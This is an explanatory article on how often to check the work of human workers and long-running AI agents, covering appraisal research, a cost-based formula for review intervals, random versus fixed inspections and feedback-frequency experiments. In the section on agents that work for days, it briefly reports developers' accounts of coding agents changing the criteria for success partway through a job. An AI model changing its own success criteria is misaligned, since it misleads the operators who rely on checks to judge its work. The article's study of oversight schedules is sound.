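# How often to check on workers and AI agents: check-ins, feedback and performance review

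## What a supervisor's check is for

Most people who work for an organisation have a supervisor who answers for their work. A check, in the broad sense, is any occasion on which the supervisor looks at work, finished or unfinished, and can correct it. The supervisor might read a draft, listen in on a call, go through the week's orders, or ask the worker how the work is going. Checks take time that both people could spend on something else, so the supervisor has to decide how often they are worth making. Some AI systems now work on a task for hours or days without anyone directing each step, and a person has to decide when to check their work too.

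Nearly every organisation of any size has a formal system for reviewing its workers' performance. Murphy and DeNisi (2023), in *New approaches to dealing with performance management*, cite a 2014 survey in which nearly 97% of about 400 human resources managers said their organisations conducted performance appraisals. They also cite a 2021 survey of 472 organisations in 22 countries, virtually all of which had a formal system. There is much less agreement on what these checks are for, and the right frequency depends on their purpose.

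### Four jobs for one check

A check can serve four purposes: finding errors, teaching the worker, motivating the worker through accountability, and informing decisions about pay and dismissal. Each purpose, on its own, would call for a different timetable.

A purchasing clerk in her first month at a lift-repair firm might think that "ex works" prices include delivery, when the term means that the buyer collects the goods from the supplier and pays for the transport. If she places two orders a day with a parts supplier that quotes prices this way, she will book no lorry for any of them and enter each one in the accounts as cheaper than it really is.

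If her supervisor only wants to catch the error, how often to check depends on how long an order can be changed. Suppose the supplier lets customers change an order until the evening. Checking every afternoon then catches each mistake while the order can still be changed, whereas checking only on Fridays turns up ten wrong orders, some of them already holding up a repair.

Checks meant to teach need a different schedule. The supervisor does best to sit down with the clerk over her first few orders, while she still remembers why she read the term as she did, and to look again some days later to see whether she has learned from the explanation. After that, teaching requires no more checks. Murphy and DeNisi similarly distinguish new from experienced staff. People new to a role may need someone to explain the standard and show them where their work falls short. Experienced people usually know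 both already, and are likely to hear the same information as nagging.

The supervisor can hold the clerk to account without reading most of her orders. It may be enough that the clerk expects unpredictable checks on a few of them for as long as she has the job. But expecting checks would not stop her from getting the delivery terms wrong, because she is already trying hard, and more effort would only make her faster without correcting the mistake.

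A judgement about pay or dismissal needs the longest wait. After one month, the clerk's record mostly reflects a single misunderstanding, so it is a poor guide to the kind of clerk she will become. Six months or a year of orders, from several suppliers and from busy and slack periods, would be a fairer basis. But if the firm decides to dismiss her, it will want notes of what the supervisor found and told her along the way, which can only come from the earlier checks.

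Organisations often use a single procedure for several of these jobs. *Multiple Uses of Performance Appraisal* (Cleveland, Murphy and Williams, 1989) analysed 106 replies to a questionnaire sent to 243 psychologists employed in industry. The replies described four general uses of appraisal: comparing employees with one another, for instance to set pay; identifying each person's strengths and weaknesses, for instance to plan training; testing other personnel systems; and keeping a record. Many organisations used appraisal for both of the first two purposes. The list does not include catching an error in time to stop it, which makes sense for a procedure that usually happens once a year.

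According to Murphy and DeNisi, the first two uses conflict. A decision about a raise needs a reliable measure of someone's overall level, while a training plan needs detail about what that person does well and badly. A system that is good at collecting one kind of information is often poor at collecting the other. A simpler problem is that the clerk has a reason to stop asking about delivery terms if she knows that every question will count towards her rating.

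### Check-ins, feedback, performance reviews and span of control

A *check-in* is a short, regular conversation between supervisor and worker about current work. The *Performance Management Officer Manual* (2026), guidance for the US federal government from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), recommends check-ins every month or quarter. Its script for supervisors includes questions such as "What obstacles have you encountered?" and "What support do you need?" These are good questions for a worker who knows that something is wrong, but the clerk does not know. She would honestly answer that the orders were going well, and the supervisor would learn of the error only by asking to see an order.

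*Feedback* is information that someone gives a worker about how well the work was done. *Feedback Interventions* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1998) defines it in much the same way. Feedback can come in a check-in, a yearly review or a note on the clerk's desk. A supervisor can also check work without giving any. If he corrects the orders each afternoon without telling the clerk, he fixes that day's errors, but the clerk is likely to repeat them. Giving feedback doesn't guarantee that the worker learns from it, either. Kluger and DeNisi pooled earlier experiments and found that feedback improved performance on average but lowered it in more than a third of cases.

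A *performance review*, often called a performance appraisal, is a formal judgement of a worker over a period, and pay or promotion often depends on it. *Employee Performance Management*, a survey of twenty years of research, describes the usual form as an interview, typically once a year, in which the supervisor assesses the employee on a fixed set of dimensions and assigns a score. OPM's manual puts the review at the end of an annual cycle. The supervisor goes through the year's evidence, writes a narrative and proposes a rating, which other managers then compare with the ratings of other staff. The first common supervisor error the manual lists is waiting until the end of the year to discuss performance.

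US federal rules define an intermediate kind of check, the "progress review", as communicating with the employee about performance compared with the standards for the job, according to the text FindLaw reproduced in January 2025. The "rating of record" is the official rating at the end of the appraisal period. *Performance Management Services*, an OPM fact sheet for agencies, lists three progress reviews a year, including one at midyear, among OPM's new requirements.

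The name of a meeting is a poor guide to which of these an organisation is doing, and what happens to the notes afterwards is a better one. Supervisors for the State of Oregon complete quarterly "check-ins", but they enter them in the state's personnel system, employees can file a written rebuttal, and some can appeal through the grievance procedure. An employee would be wise to prepare for such a check-in as for a small performance review.

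*Span of control* is the number of workers who report directly to one supervisor. It limits everything the other terms describe. A supervisor who gives each worker half an hour a week spends four hours on a team of eight. A team of twenty takes ten hours, a quarter of a forty-hour week, not counting time spent reading the work itself. As the team grows, the supervisor eventually has to check each person less often or less thoroughly, or hand some of the checking to someone else.

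### Doing it once and doing it for months

Once the clerk understands "ex works", she can show it by correctly reading a quotation her supervisor gives her and booking the lorry. This shows that she can do the task, but not whether she will do it properly on an ordinary day with thirty other orders waiting. Psychologists who study work call what she can do *maximum performance* and what she usually does *typical performance*.

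Klehe and Anderson's *Working Hard and Working Smart* (2007) compared the two on a task close to the clerk's own. 138 people, recruited through a university psychology department, spent an hour and a half looking up computer hardware prices in two online catalogues. Each worked alone, at a computer with games and an open internet connection. About halfway through, the experimenter came back into the room, watched for five minutes and left.

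People entered 0.65 correct prices a minute before the experimenter's visit, 0.87 while the experimenter watched, and 0.70 afterwards. The difference between before and after was too small to distinguish from chance, so the five-minute visit raised output for only about five minutes. According to the logs, the extra output came from people spending more of their time on the task and clicking faster. They spent 82% of the watched period on the task, compared with 70% of the time before it and 59% after it. Their score for how efficiently they moved through the catalogues did not improve under observation and was, if anything, lower.

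The ranking of individuals also shifted. Output in the two unwatched stretches correlated at 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match. Output in the watched five minutes correlated with output in those stretches at only 0.65 and 0.49. A supervisor who stands behind each clerk for a few minutes will therefore get a fair idea of who is able, but a weaker idea of who works well unwatched. The experiment lasted only an afternoon, and Klehe and Anderson deliberately chose a tedious task so that enthusiasm would wear off quickly (eight people walked out). It cannot show what happens over months in a job that someone cares about keeping.

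Workers who have shown competence can lose it by slackening their effort or by forgetting skills they no longer use. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports on skills that involve some physical movement, estimates that people lose half their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months without use, and half their gains in speed after about thirteen months. If that gap holds within a single job, someone returning to a neglected task may still look quick and assured while making more mistakes. The exact figures may not apply to the clerk, because reading a quotation is not a physical skill, but she is still more at risk of forgetting how to fill in a yearly customs form than how to read the delivery terms she sees every day.

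Workers can also drift from the standard without forgetting it. Suppose a firm requires three quotations for any large order. In a busy week the clerk gets two, nothing bad happens, and two becomes normal. By summer the clerk gets only one. A supervisor who compares June with May sees no change, and would notice the drift only by going back to the written rule.

The last kind of slip is building on an earlier mistake. Suppose nobody catches the misread terms. The clerk enters costs that are too low into a spreadsheet that compares suppliers, the spreadsheet ranks this supplier first, and her manager signs a two-year contract based on that ranking. Every step after the first was done carefully. Explaining "ex works" to the clerk now will correct her next order, but the firm will still have the contract.

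### Agents that work for days

A long-running AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts with tools for hours or days without a person directing each step. It is usually built around a language model, which receives a goal and uses other software to open files, run programs or search the web. The model uses the result of each step to decide the next. The operator is the person who is responsible for the agent's work and can stop or correct it.

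Software developers were early to work this way. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents on their own projects, then analysed 102 Reddit discussion threads. They started from the engineer Thomas Sheridan's older account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, in which the supervisor plans, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns. This account did not quite fit because the developers often stopped monitoring altogether, so the researchers added a "Wait" stage and a separate "Review" stage for when the developer comes back to the finished work. During the wait, some people set another agent going, and one said they might just watch YouTube.

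People vary in how long they leave agents unchecked. One developer on Reddit described agents that, given a good enough plan, run "for days without interruption" and produce clean code. Others had to watch for agents that changed the criteria for success partway through a job. One complained of "scope drift over long sessions", in which the agent built on its own earlier assumptions. These are the last two of the clerk's slips, drift and compounding. All these anecdotes come from threads that the researchers picked because people in them had a lot to say about supervision, so they show that such things happen, but not how often.

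Anyone who sets a review schedule, for a person or an agent, has to decide how long work can run unchecked before correcting it takes more time than checking would have. Suppose each of the clerk's wrong orders takes an hour to sort out and an afternoon check takes fifteen minutes. Left alone for her first month of twenty working days, she places forty wrong orders, which take forty hours to put right. Twenty checks would have taken five. A year later, she knows the terms, and a new misunderstanding of that size comes up perhaps once a year. Daily checks would now take more than sixty hours a year to prevent about forty hours of corrections, so the supervisor should check less often. A short formula gives the new interval from the rate of errors, the damage they do and the time a check takes. An agent doing the clerk's job might place those first forty wrong orders before lunch, so a check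 every afternoon, which was frequent enough for her, would come too late to stop any of them.

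## How to set the interval between checks

The best interval between checks minimizes the combined cost of checks and uncaught errors. The same formula applies to a clerk, a standby generator or an AI agent.

### The basic rule

The supervisor uses the formula to calculate the *review interval*, T, which is the working time between checks, from three quantities. The *cost of a check*, c, is the fixed cost of one check, however much work there is to look at. The *error rate*, λ (lambda), is the expected number of new consequential errors per hour of work. The *damage rate*, d, is the cost that one uncorrected error adds per hour.

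Assume for now that every check finds every error. With one check every T hours, the checks cost c/T per hour. Over the same T hours the worker makes λT errors on average. An error made just after a check lasts almost the whole interval, and one made just before the next check lasts hardly any time, so the average error lasts T/2 hours and does dT/2 of damage. Multiplying the number of errors by the damage each one does, then dividing by T to get an hourly figure, gives λdT/2. The total is:

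cost per hour = c/T + λdT/2

As T grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The sum is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + λd/2, equals zero, which happens at:

T* = √(2c/(λd))

Suppose the lift-repair firm has an AI agent merge its suppliers' price lists into one catalogue. About once in twenty hours of work (λ = 0.05), the agent makes a consequential error, such as reading the price of a box of ten bolts as the price of one bolt. Each hour the error continues, the agent adds entries that will cost $40 to redo (d = $40). Each check takes $50 of the operator's time (c = $50), most of it spent getting reacquainted with the job. The best interval is √50, or about 7.1 hours, and the total cost is $14.14 an hour.

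Checking every hour would cost $51 an hour, nearly all of it for the checks. Checking once every 24 working hours would cost about $26 an hour, nearly all of it for errors. But near the best interval, the exact choice matters little. One check per eight-hour day costs $14.25 an hour, eleven cents more than the minimum, and an interval half or twice the ideal length raises the total by only 25%. The square root also reduces the effect of bad estimates. An operator who thinks errors are four times rarer than they are will wait twice as long between checks as he should, which also raises the total by 25%.

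Checks and errors cost the same at the best interval, here $7.07 an hour each. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) notes the same balance for computer faults that go undetected when they happen. A supervisor can use this balance without knowing λ or d, by comparing the hours spent on checks over a few months with the hours that late discovery added to corrections. If the checks took far more hours, they can be less frequent.

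By her second year, the purchasing clerk has only about one serious misunderstanding a year, so the formula gives an interval of about eight working days between checks. Checks and corrections together would then take about sixteen hours a year, roughly a quarter of what daily checks would take.

Computer engineers use the same rule to decide how often a program should save its work. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, considered a computer that fails at random and must return to its last save, or checkpoint. The best time between saves is the square root of (2 × the time a save takes × the average time between failures). On one IBM 360/50, a save took 15 seconds and failures came nearly 15 hours apart, so the best interval was about 21 minutes. Practitioners still used the rule fifty years later, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with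 Availability as an Objective Function* (2024).

Young assumed that someone notices a failure at once, but a misread price list goes unnoticed until somebody looks. *Inspection Policies*, a textbook chapter on checking equipment such as standby generators, covers faults that stay hidden until a check. It gives the same formula, because a hidden fault also lasts half an interval on average. The formula is approximate for a machine that is replaced after one failure, but with the catalogue figures the chapter's exact equation gives 6.7 hours instead of 7.1, a difference too small to matter.

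A more serious weakness is that the rule treats errors as independent events that arrive at a steady rate. Young knew that failures cluster in practice, because "you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't." AI agents' errors also cluster, so an operator who has just found one has reason to check again sooner than the formula gives.

### Missed errors and growing damage

Supervisors overlook things. Let p, the *detection probability*, be the chance that a check finds an error that is present. An error still waits T/2 hours on average for its first check, but each time a check misses it, it lasts another full interval. Finding it takes 1/p checks on average, of which 1/p − 1 are misses. The average error therefore lasts T/2 + T(1/p − 1) hours, which simplifies to T(1/p − 1/2). Putting this in place of T/2 gives:

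T* = √(c/(λd(1/p − 1/2)))

When p = 1, this reduces to the basic rule. If the operator catches only half the errors at each check, the best interval falls from 7.1 to 4.1 hours and the total cost rises from $14.14 to $24.49 an hour. Staying with 7.1 hours would cost $28.28 an hour, so checking more often avoids only about a quarter of the extra cost. Catching more errors at each check can save more. A $100 check that finds 80% of errors, made every 8.2 hours, costs no more overall than a $50 check that finds half of them, made twice as often.

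This calculation assumes that checks are independent, which is wrong if the operator missed the error for a reason that will still hold next time. A supervisor who shares the clerk's mistaken belief that "ex works" includes delivery could check the orders every hour and never correct one. More frequent checks would not help, though a second reviewer might. For independent checks that take time and can miss a failure, *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for any pattern of failures.

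Damage can also grow, as it did when the clerk's misreading led to a two-year contract. Suppose an error in the catalogue starts by costing $40 an hour, and this figure grows at a continuous rate of 30% an hour, doubling about every 2.3 hours. With growth rate g, an error that has lasted a hours has cost d(e^(ga) − 1)/g, where e is about 2.718. Averaging this over errors of every age up to T, adding c/T and looking for the lowest total leads to the condition:

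e^(gT)(gT − 1) + 1 = cg²/(λd)

You can find the best interval with a spreadsheet, since no square-root formula gives it in this case. With perfect detection, the best interval is about 4.4 hours and the cost is $18.55 an hour.

When errors compound, the best interval changes less than the cost of choosing the wrong one. Checking once every 24 working hours costs about $26 an hour when damage is steady, but more than $1,200 an hour when it compounds. With steady damage, halving the best interval is as bad as doubling it, but with compounding, halving it adds 37% to the cost and doubling it adds 74%. An operator who suspects that errors compound, but does not know how fast, should therefore err toward a shorter interval.

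### Only the fixed cost sets the interval

Reading the work also takes time, and a longer interval leaves more to read. Suppose that reading one hour's worth of the agent's output costs v dollars. A check after T hours then costs c + vT, which is c/T + v per hour. The v term doesn't depend on T, because the operator reads each entry once whatever the batch size, so it raises the total cost without changing the best interval. The cost of fixing an error doesn't affect the best interval either, provided that the fix doesn't get more expensive with delay.

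So c should include only the costs the operator incurs at every check, such as recalling the instructions, opening the files, and stopping and restarting the agent. Reducing these costs makes frequent checks worthwhile. If a good progress log cut c from $50 to $12.50, the best interval would halve to about 3.5 hours, and the combined cost of fixed effort and damage would also halve.

Each check may take less time when there is less work to review. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each check along the way took 38% less time on average than a check made only at the end, because people had only the latest steps to think about. They still spent more time checking in total because they made more checks.

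### Where to put a limited number of checks

Some work is hard to check in separate parts. An editor who wants to judge chapter five of a report may have to reread the first four, so each check takes more work than the one before. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, worked out how this affects the timing of checks when a person can make only a few.

In their model an agent builds something in a known number of stages, such as the sections of a web page. A person knows what the result should be like but cannot put all of it into the instructions. At each check the person looks at everything so far and comments on it, and the agent revises the work and carries on. The best schedule minimises the final mismatch with the person's wishes plus the cost of the checks. Luo and Ding make five assumptions:

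- What the person wants from later stages does not depend on the agent's earlier drafts.
- The expected error in a new stage depends only on how many stages have passed since the last check.
- That error grows with each further stage.
- Review leaves the same fraction of the error in every stage it covers.
- A check costs more the later it comes.

If checks all cost the same, the best schedule spaces them evenly, give or take one stage, much like the basic rule with its single T. If later checks cost more, Luo and Ding prove that in any best schedule the gap before each check is at least as long as the gap before the previous one. This is because adding a stage before the first of three checks delays all three and makes them more expensive, while adding it just before the third affects only the third. If costs rise steeply enough, the best schedule puts one check after each of the first few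 stages and none after that. The theorem about gaps does not cover the unchecked stretch after the last check.

In the model, an agent goes wrong because it grows less sure of what the person wants. The model leaves out one of the clerk's problems, which is that a fault in an early stage can spread to the stages that build on it.

Luo and Ding also give an algorithm that finds the best schedule when the error grows by equal amounts and the burden of a check is proportional to the number of stages read. The user supplies the number of stages, the number of checks, κ (kappa) and η (eta). κ is the fraction of the error that remains after review, and η is the burden of reading one more stage relative to the uncertainty that a stage adds.

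The algorithm starts with one stage before each check and none after the last. It then assigns the remaining stages one at a time, each where it adds least to the total. Adding a stage to a gap of n stages increases the total by κ(n + 1) for the extra error, plus η for every check that moves. Adding a stage to an unchecked final stretch of n stages increases the total by n + 1, because no review reduces the error there and no check moves.

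In an example with ten stages and three checks, κ is 0.2 and η is 0.4. Putting one stage before each check leaves seven to place. The first of these would add 1.6 before the first check, 1.2 before the second, 0.8 before the third and 1.0 at the end, so it goes before the third check, where it adds the least. Once the other six are placed, the gaps before the checks are one, three and five stages long. The checks therefore come after stages 1, 4 and 9, and stage 10 is left unchecked.

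Luo and Ding tested such schedules in two experiments. In one, a language model wrote the "related work" sections of 40 scientific papers, one paragraph at a time, from each paper's title and abstract. These sections relate a paper to earlier studies. In the other, a model built ten web pages, section by section, from short prompts. The "human" reviewer was also a language model, which had the paper's real related-work section or a full description of the intended page. The same model, in separate sessions, scored the finished work from 1 to 10.

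The table gives the average scores and their standard errors, which indicate how much an average would typically change with a different sample of papers or pages. A token is a chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.

| Checks after stages | Related work: score | Related work: tokens read | Web page: score | Web page: sum of stage numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 ± 0.16 | 0 | 4.36 ± 0.28 | 0 |
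| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 ± 0.18 | 511 | 6.21 ± 0.30 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 ± 0.12 | 819 | 7.74 ± 0.21 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 ± 0.18 | 1,122 | 7.04 ± 0.23 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 ± 0.13 | 1,180 | 7.56 ± 0.20 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 ± 0.12 | 1,797 | 6.58 ± 0.26 | 24 |

For related work, checks after stages 1, 4 and 9 produced a score of 5.06 and required the reviewer to read 1,122 tokens. Late checks produced a score of 5.05 but required 1,797 tokens of reading. With no checks, the score was 3.93. Having three checks clearly mattered, but their timing made no visible difference to quality, since most of the differences between the five schedules are no bigger than a standard error. The advantage of early checks was that the reviewer had less to read, because the drafts were shorter.

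Timing mattered more for the web pages. Pages checked after stages 1, 3 and 6 scored over a point higher than pages checked late, and a point and a half higher than pages checked after the first three stages. Pages checked at even intervals came within 0.18 of the top score, again less than a standard error, and did better than pages checked after stages 1, 4 and 9, a schedule whose gaps grow. Luo and Ding added up the stage numbers in this task instead of measuring reading effort.

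A model that reviews a page and then marks it may also favour pages that followed its own advice. The experiments are a reason not to leave every check until late, but they are only weak evidence that growing gaps between checks work better than even ones. The argument for growing gaps depends on the theorem, and therefore on whether the reviewer has to reread.

The human participants in Zhou and colleagues' study also gained from catching errors early. The researchers used a model to decide where to place the checks. In the model, one wrong step spoils every step after it, and a person who notices something wrong must go back to the last check, look through the steps one by one to find where the trouble began, and wait while the agent redoes the rest. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the set of checks that takes the least total time.

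People needed 229 seconds per task with these checks and 265 with a single check at the end, a saving of 13.5%. They saved about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle. When it came late, the extra checks made them 4.5% slower. Zhou and colleagues had planted the errors, and the participants tried no other schedule of intermediate checks, so the experiment cannot show whether the gaps between checks should grow.

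### Letting each check set the next

All these schedules require an error rate in advance, but error rates change. *Inspection Policies* reproduces a result for changing rates from Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*. The number of checks per hour should be √(λd/(2c)) at every moment, where λ is the current error rate. If a new clerk's error rate falls to a quarter of what it was, the interval between checks on her work should double.

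Her supervisor does not know the current rate, but each check gives some evidence about it. That is a reason to wait longer after a check that finds nothing wrong and to come back soon after one that finds a bad error. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adjusts the interval this way for coding agents, with a second language model as the checker. The checker first looks at the agent's work after five steps. If the work is broadly on track, the next gap is two steps longer, up to a limit of twenty. If the agent is stuck or about to make matters worse, the checker discards the step the agent was about to take, and the gap goes back to five.

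Wang and colleagues first tried fixed intervals on 300 real software issues. Their agent had failed on 155 of these when working alone. It solved 24% of those 155 when checked every three steps and 14% when checked every fifteen. On the 145 issues it had solved alone, it succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval. Frequent checks therefore helped mainly where the work was going badly, which nobody can know beforehand. The agent might also have solved some of the 155 on a second attempt without any help.

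They then tested the adaptive schedule with a weaker agent, built on Google's older Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and kept the checker's methods the same throughout:

| Schedule | Issues solved | Checks per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 42.3% | 5.9 |
| Every 3 steps | 45.7% | 12.5 |
| Every 5 steps | 42.0% | 8.0 |
| Every 7 steps | 33.3% | 5.1 |

The adaptive schedule matched checking every five steps on issues solved, with about a quarter fewer checks. Checking every three steps solved slightly more issues, but Wang and colleagues could not distinguish the difference from chance, and it took more than twice as many checks as the adaptive schedule. The extra checks might be worth paying for when the checker is a cheap model, but they wouldn't be if each check cost $50.

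### Fixed or unpredictable times

Everything so far concerns accidental errors. But a worker who can also choose how hard to work may work harder just before a check. The usual remedy is to make checks unpredictable.

Checks at random times catch errors later, on average, than evenly spaced ones. If a check is equally likely at any moment, the gaps between checks vary in length, and an error is more likely to fall in a long gap because long gaps take up more of the time. The average wait for the next check is the whole average interval, T, instead of half of it. For the catalogue agent, the best average interval becomes 5 hours and the total cost $20 an hour instead of $14.14. The extra $5.86 an hour is worth paying only if not knowing when a check will come changes how someone works.

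Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, worked out when it is. In their model, a firm's quality switches at random between high and low, but the firm can make high quality more likely through effort that outsiders cannot see. An inspector can pay to find out the current quality and make it public, and the firm earns more when its reputation is good. The inspector looks for the best timing that keeps the firm at full effort throughout. The inspector may also value the information for its own sake, as when school inspection results help parents choose a school.

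With fixed inspection dates, a firm has least reason to make an effort just after an inspection, because the next one is far away and quality may well change by chance before then. The firm can slacken and then tidy up as the date approaches, which Varas and colleagues call "window dressing". To keep the firm working even on the day after an inspection, an inspector who cares only about effort has to set the dates closer together than the rest of the period requires.

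Random inspections at a constant rate avoid that waste because the next one is always equally likely to come soon. With the values behind one of the paper's charts and a year as the unit of time, the formulas give a maximum of 16.5 months between fixed inspections. Random inspections maintain the same effort at an average of one every 39 months.

An inspector who wants only information should set a fixed date for the next inspection instead of choosing one at random, though the date may depend on the last result. Right after an inspection the quality is known, so a second visit a week later would reveal almost nothing, and random timing wastes some visits in this way. It is better to wait until there is enough doubt about the quality to justify another visit. Varas and colleagues give the example of US aircraft, which undergo one kind of check every 400 to 600 flight hours.

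When both aims matter, the best policy can be a mixture. After each inspection, a firm gets a "holiday", a fixed period without inspections. When firms' holidays end, an inspector with many firms visits some of them immediately and puts the rest into a pool, where it visits firms at random at a constant rate. Any firm that gets a visit starts a new holiday. A manager could run the same scheme with two lists of employees.

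Fixed dates work better when inspections are cheap, because an inspector who values information will then inspect so often that the firm never has time to slacken, and random timing would add nothing. As inspections become more expensive, they become less frequent, so keeping up the firm's effort becomes harder and random timing works better. Random timing also works better when effort costs the firm a great deal.

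These results depend on the firm caring about its reputation and paying no fines. If the fine were large enough, even a tiny chance of inspection would keep the firm working. Varas and colleagues expect that limited fines would make fixed dates more attractive. They also assume that an inspection always reveals the true quality and that the inspector sticks to the announced policy. An employee whose prospects depend on a manager's opinion is in a similar position to the firm, but the manager will miss things and may well skip a check in a busy week.

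In other models, the best schedule depends on the job. In Ball and colleagues (2023), *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, a worker has a long project that ends in a breakthrough or a breakdown, and loses the job if an inspection reveals shirking. Periodic inspections are best if work mainly brings the breakthrough sooner, as it might for a chemist looking for a new drug. Random inspections are best if work mainly delays the breakdown, as it does for a technician who maintains lifts. In Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), *Relational enforcement*, the worker can admit to lapses. Fixed inspections are best in that model, and the inspector suspends them while the worker admits to not complying.

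Checks at fixed times cost less when errors are honest, like the clerk's or those of an AI agent that misreads a price list. Random checks suit rules that people are tempted to skip, such as getting three quotations for a large order. A compromise is to make one check at a random moment in each seven-hour block. An error then goes unnoticed for about 4.1 hours on average instead of 3.5, and the catalogue agent costs about $15.30 an hour, 8% more than with fixed times. The worker can't tell when the check will come, but after an early one knows there won't be another until the next block.

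## How often to give feedback: what experiments found

How often a supervisor checks work affects how soon he finds an error, but not how soon the worker hears about it. A supervisor who looks at the clerk's orders every afternoon can tell her what he found the same day, or save his notes for a monthly review. Telling her sooner gives her more chances to adjust, and in most studies people who got feedback more often did better. In some of the more careful experiments, though, they did no better, or did worse.

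### Why feedback sometimes lowers performance

The best-known evidence on feedback at work is Kluger and DeNisi's *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), which combined 607 measured effects. These came from 131 controlled studies with 12,652 participants, according to a review by the Center for Evidence-Based Management (CEBMa). On average, feedback raised performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about two thirds of the way up. But it lowered performance in 38% of cases. Neither chance nor the difference between praise and criticism could explain so many declines.

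Kluger and DeNisi's explanation is that the effect depends on where feedback directs a person's attention. It can direct attention to how to do the task, to how much effort the task needs, or to the self, including what the supervisor thinks of her and whether she is any good at the job. Feedback works better when it keeps attention on the task than when it draws attention to the self. For example, a purchasing clerk who is told "This supplier's prices leave out delivery, so book a lorry" knows what to do with the next order. If she is told "You're the least careful clerk we have", she may worry about that and still not know how to get the next order right.

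By this account, the largest gains should come when the task is familiar and the feedback helps the person learn, shows the gap between the work and the standard, and contains nothing about the self. Kluger and DeNisi thought such feedback might raise performance by more than one standard deviation. They called the theory preliminary, and much of the support for it comes from comparing studies. Studies with different feedback wording usually differ in other ways too, such as the task and the people, so these comparisons are weaker evidence of cause than an experiment that changes only the wording.

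Many experiments that gave people feedback more often also gave them more detail or added training, so the extra frequency may not have caused the improvement. Studies have found anything from no link to a strong one between getting frequent feedback and feeling better about appraisals, according to *Meta Analysis of Feedback Frequency and Appraisal Reactions*. A questionnaire could not show that frequent feedback causes people to feel better, because supervisors who talk to their staff often may also be better supervisors in other ways.

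### Weekly and monthly reports for 800 repairers

Casas-Arce, Lourenço and Martínez-Jerez (2017), in *The Performance Effect of Feedback Frequency and Detail*, varied the frequency and detail of feedback separately at Multiasistencia, a company that sends plumbers, painters and other tradespeople to repair insured homes in Spain. The 800 or so repairers are not employees, but they rely on the company for a steady supply of jobs.

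According to the 2016 working paper, the company phoned customers after a repair and asked how likely they were, from 0 to 10, to recommend it. It counted anyone who answered 6 or lower as dissatisfied. In April 2013 it told the repairers about these scores for the first time and introduced a monthly bonus. Repairers earned €0.70 per repair if they had few enough dissatisfied customers, which meant none for someone with fewer than 30 repairs that month and at most two for someone with more than 60. They could earn another €0.70 per repair for finishing 80% of repairs on time, and another €0.70 for scheduling every repair on a handheld device.

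From May to July, Casas-Arce and colleagues randomly assigned each repairer to get weekly or monthly reports. Half the reports gave only the number of dissatisfied customers, and half listed the jobs those customers had complained about in the survey. The repairers did not know they were in an experiment, or that others were getting different reports. The managers were so sure faster information would help that they allowed only a quarter of the repairers to get monthly reports.

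| Report | Repairers | Dissatisfied customers, January–April | Dissatisfied customers, May–July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly, total only | 98 | 13.0% | 10.5% |
| Monthly, with list of jobs | 104 | 14.2% | 8.4% |
| Weekly, total only | 294 | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Weekly, with list of jobs | 291 | 14.5% | 11.2% |

Every group improved, perhaps because of the new bonus. Repairers who got a monthly list improved most. Their share of dissatisfied customers fell by 3.4 percentage points more than the share in the group with monthly totals, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Part of that difference comes from the monthly-list group's slightly worse starting point. During the experiment, its share of dissatisfied customers was 2.2 points lower than in the group with monthly totals, or about a fifth lower. Neither weekly group did detectably better than the group with monthly totals.

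The weekly lists contained the same information as the monthly list but arrived sooner, so a repairer who used all of it should have done at least as well with them. Casas-Arce and colleagues think people gave too much weight to the latest report and neglected earlier ones. A repairer who did this with monthly reports would still be using a month of results, but one with weekly reports would be using only a week's. Each report covered only its own period, so repairers had to search through old emails to see earlier results.

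Lost bonuses are another possible explanation, but they cannot account for all the results. A repairer who learned in the first week that a dissatisfied customer had already cost him the month's bonus might have stopped trying until the next month. Repairers on weekly reports did do worse in the rest of the month after a bad first week. But after a bad last week, they also did worse in the first week of the next month than repairers on monthly reports, even though everyone had a fresh chance at the bonus and both groups had by then received the same details.

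Casas-Arce and colleagues also checked whether bad reports had simply discouraged repairers, which should have made performance lower and more uniform. Instead, the results of repairers on weekly reports varied more after a bad report. This would happen if they were changing how they worked based on one or two jobs and only some of the changes helped. The researchers could not rule out that some repairers had also given up on the bonus.

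The evidence that monthly lists worked better is stronger than the evidence for why. Customers answered the survey for only about 15 of a repairer's 50 or so jobs a month, so a typical monthly list had just one or two entries, too few to show a repairer much about what customers dislike. The effect was limited to the customers the bonus depended on. Monthly lists raised the average score by about 0.2 points out of 10 but did not detectably increase the share of delighted customers, those who answered 9 or 10.

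The type of report made no difference to punctuality or use of the handheld device. A plumber already knows whether he finished on time, so he learns nothing new from a weekly report. A supervisor who wants to spend less time on feedback could start by dropping it for things workers can see for themselves.

After July, the company switched everyone to monthly lists, and the differences between the groups disappeared. This makes it less likely that the original result came from chance differences between the repairers in each group. But the repairers who had received monthly lists from the start also lost their lead over those who had just switched. If they had learned something lasting about customers, they should have stayed ahead for a while.

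### Chasing random changes

*Is timely information always better?* (Lurie and Swaminathan, 2009) describes four laboratory experiments in which people managed the stock of an imaginary shop. When demand contained random noise, more frequent feedback on their past decisions led to worse results.

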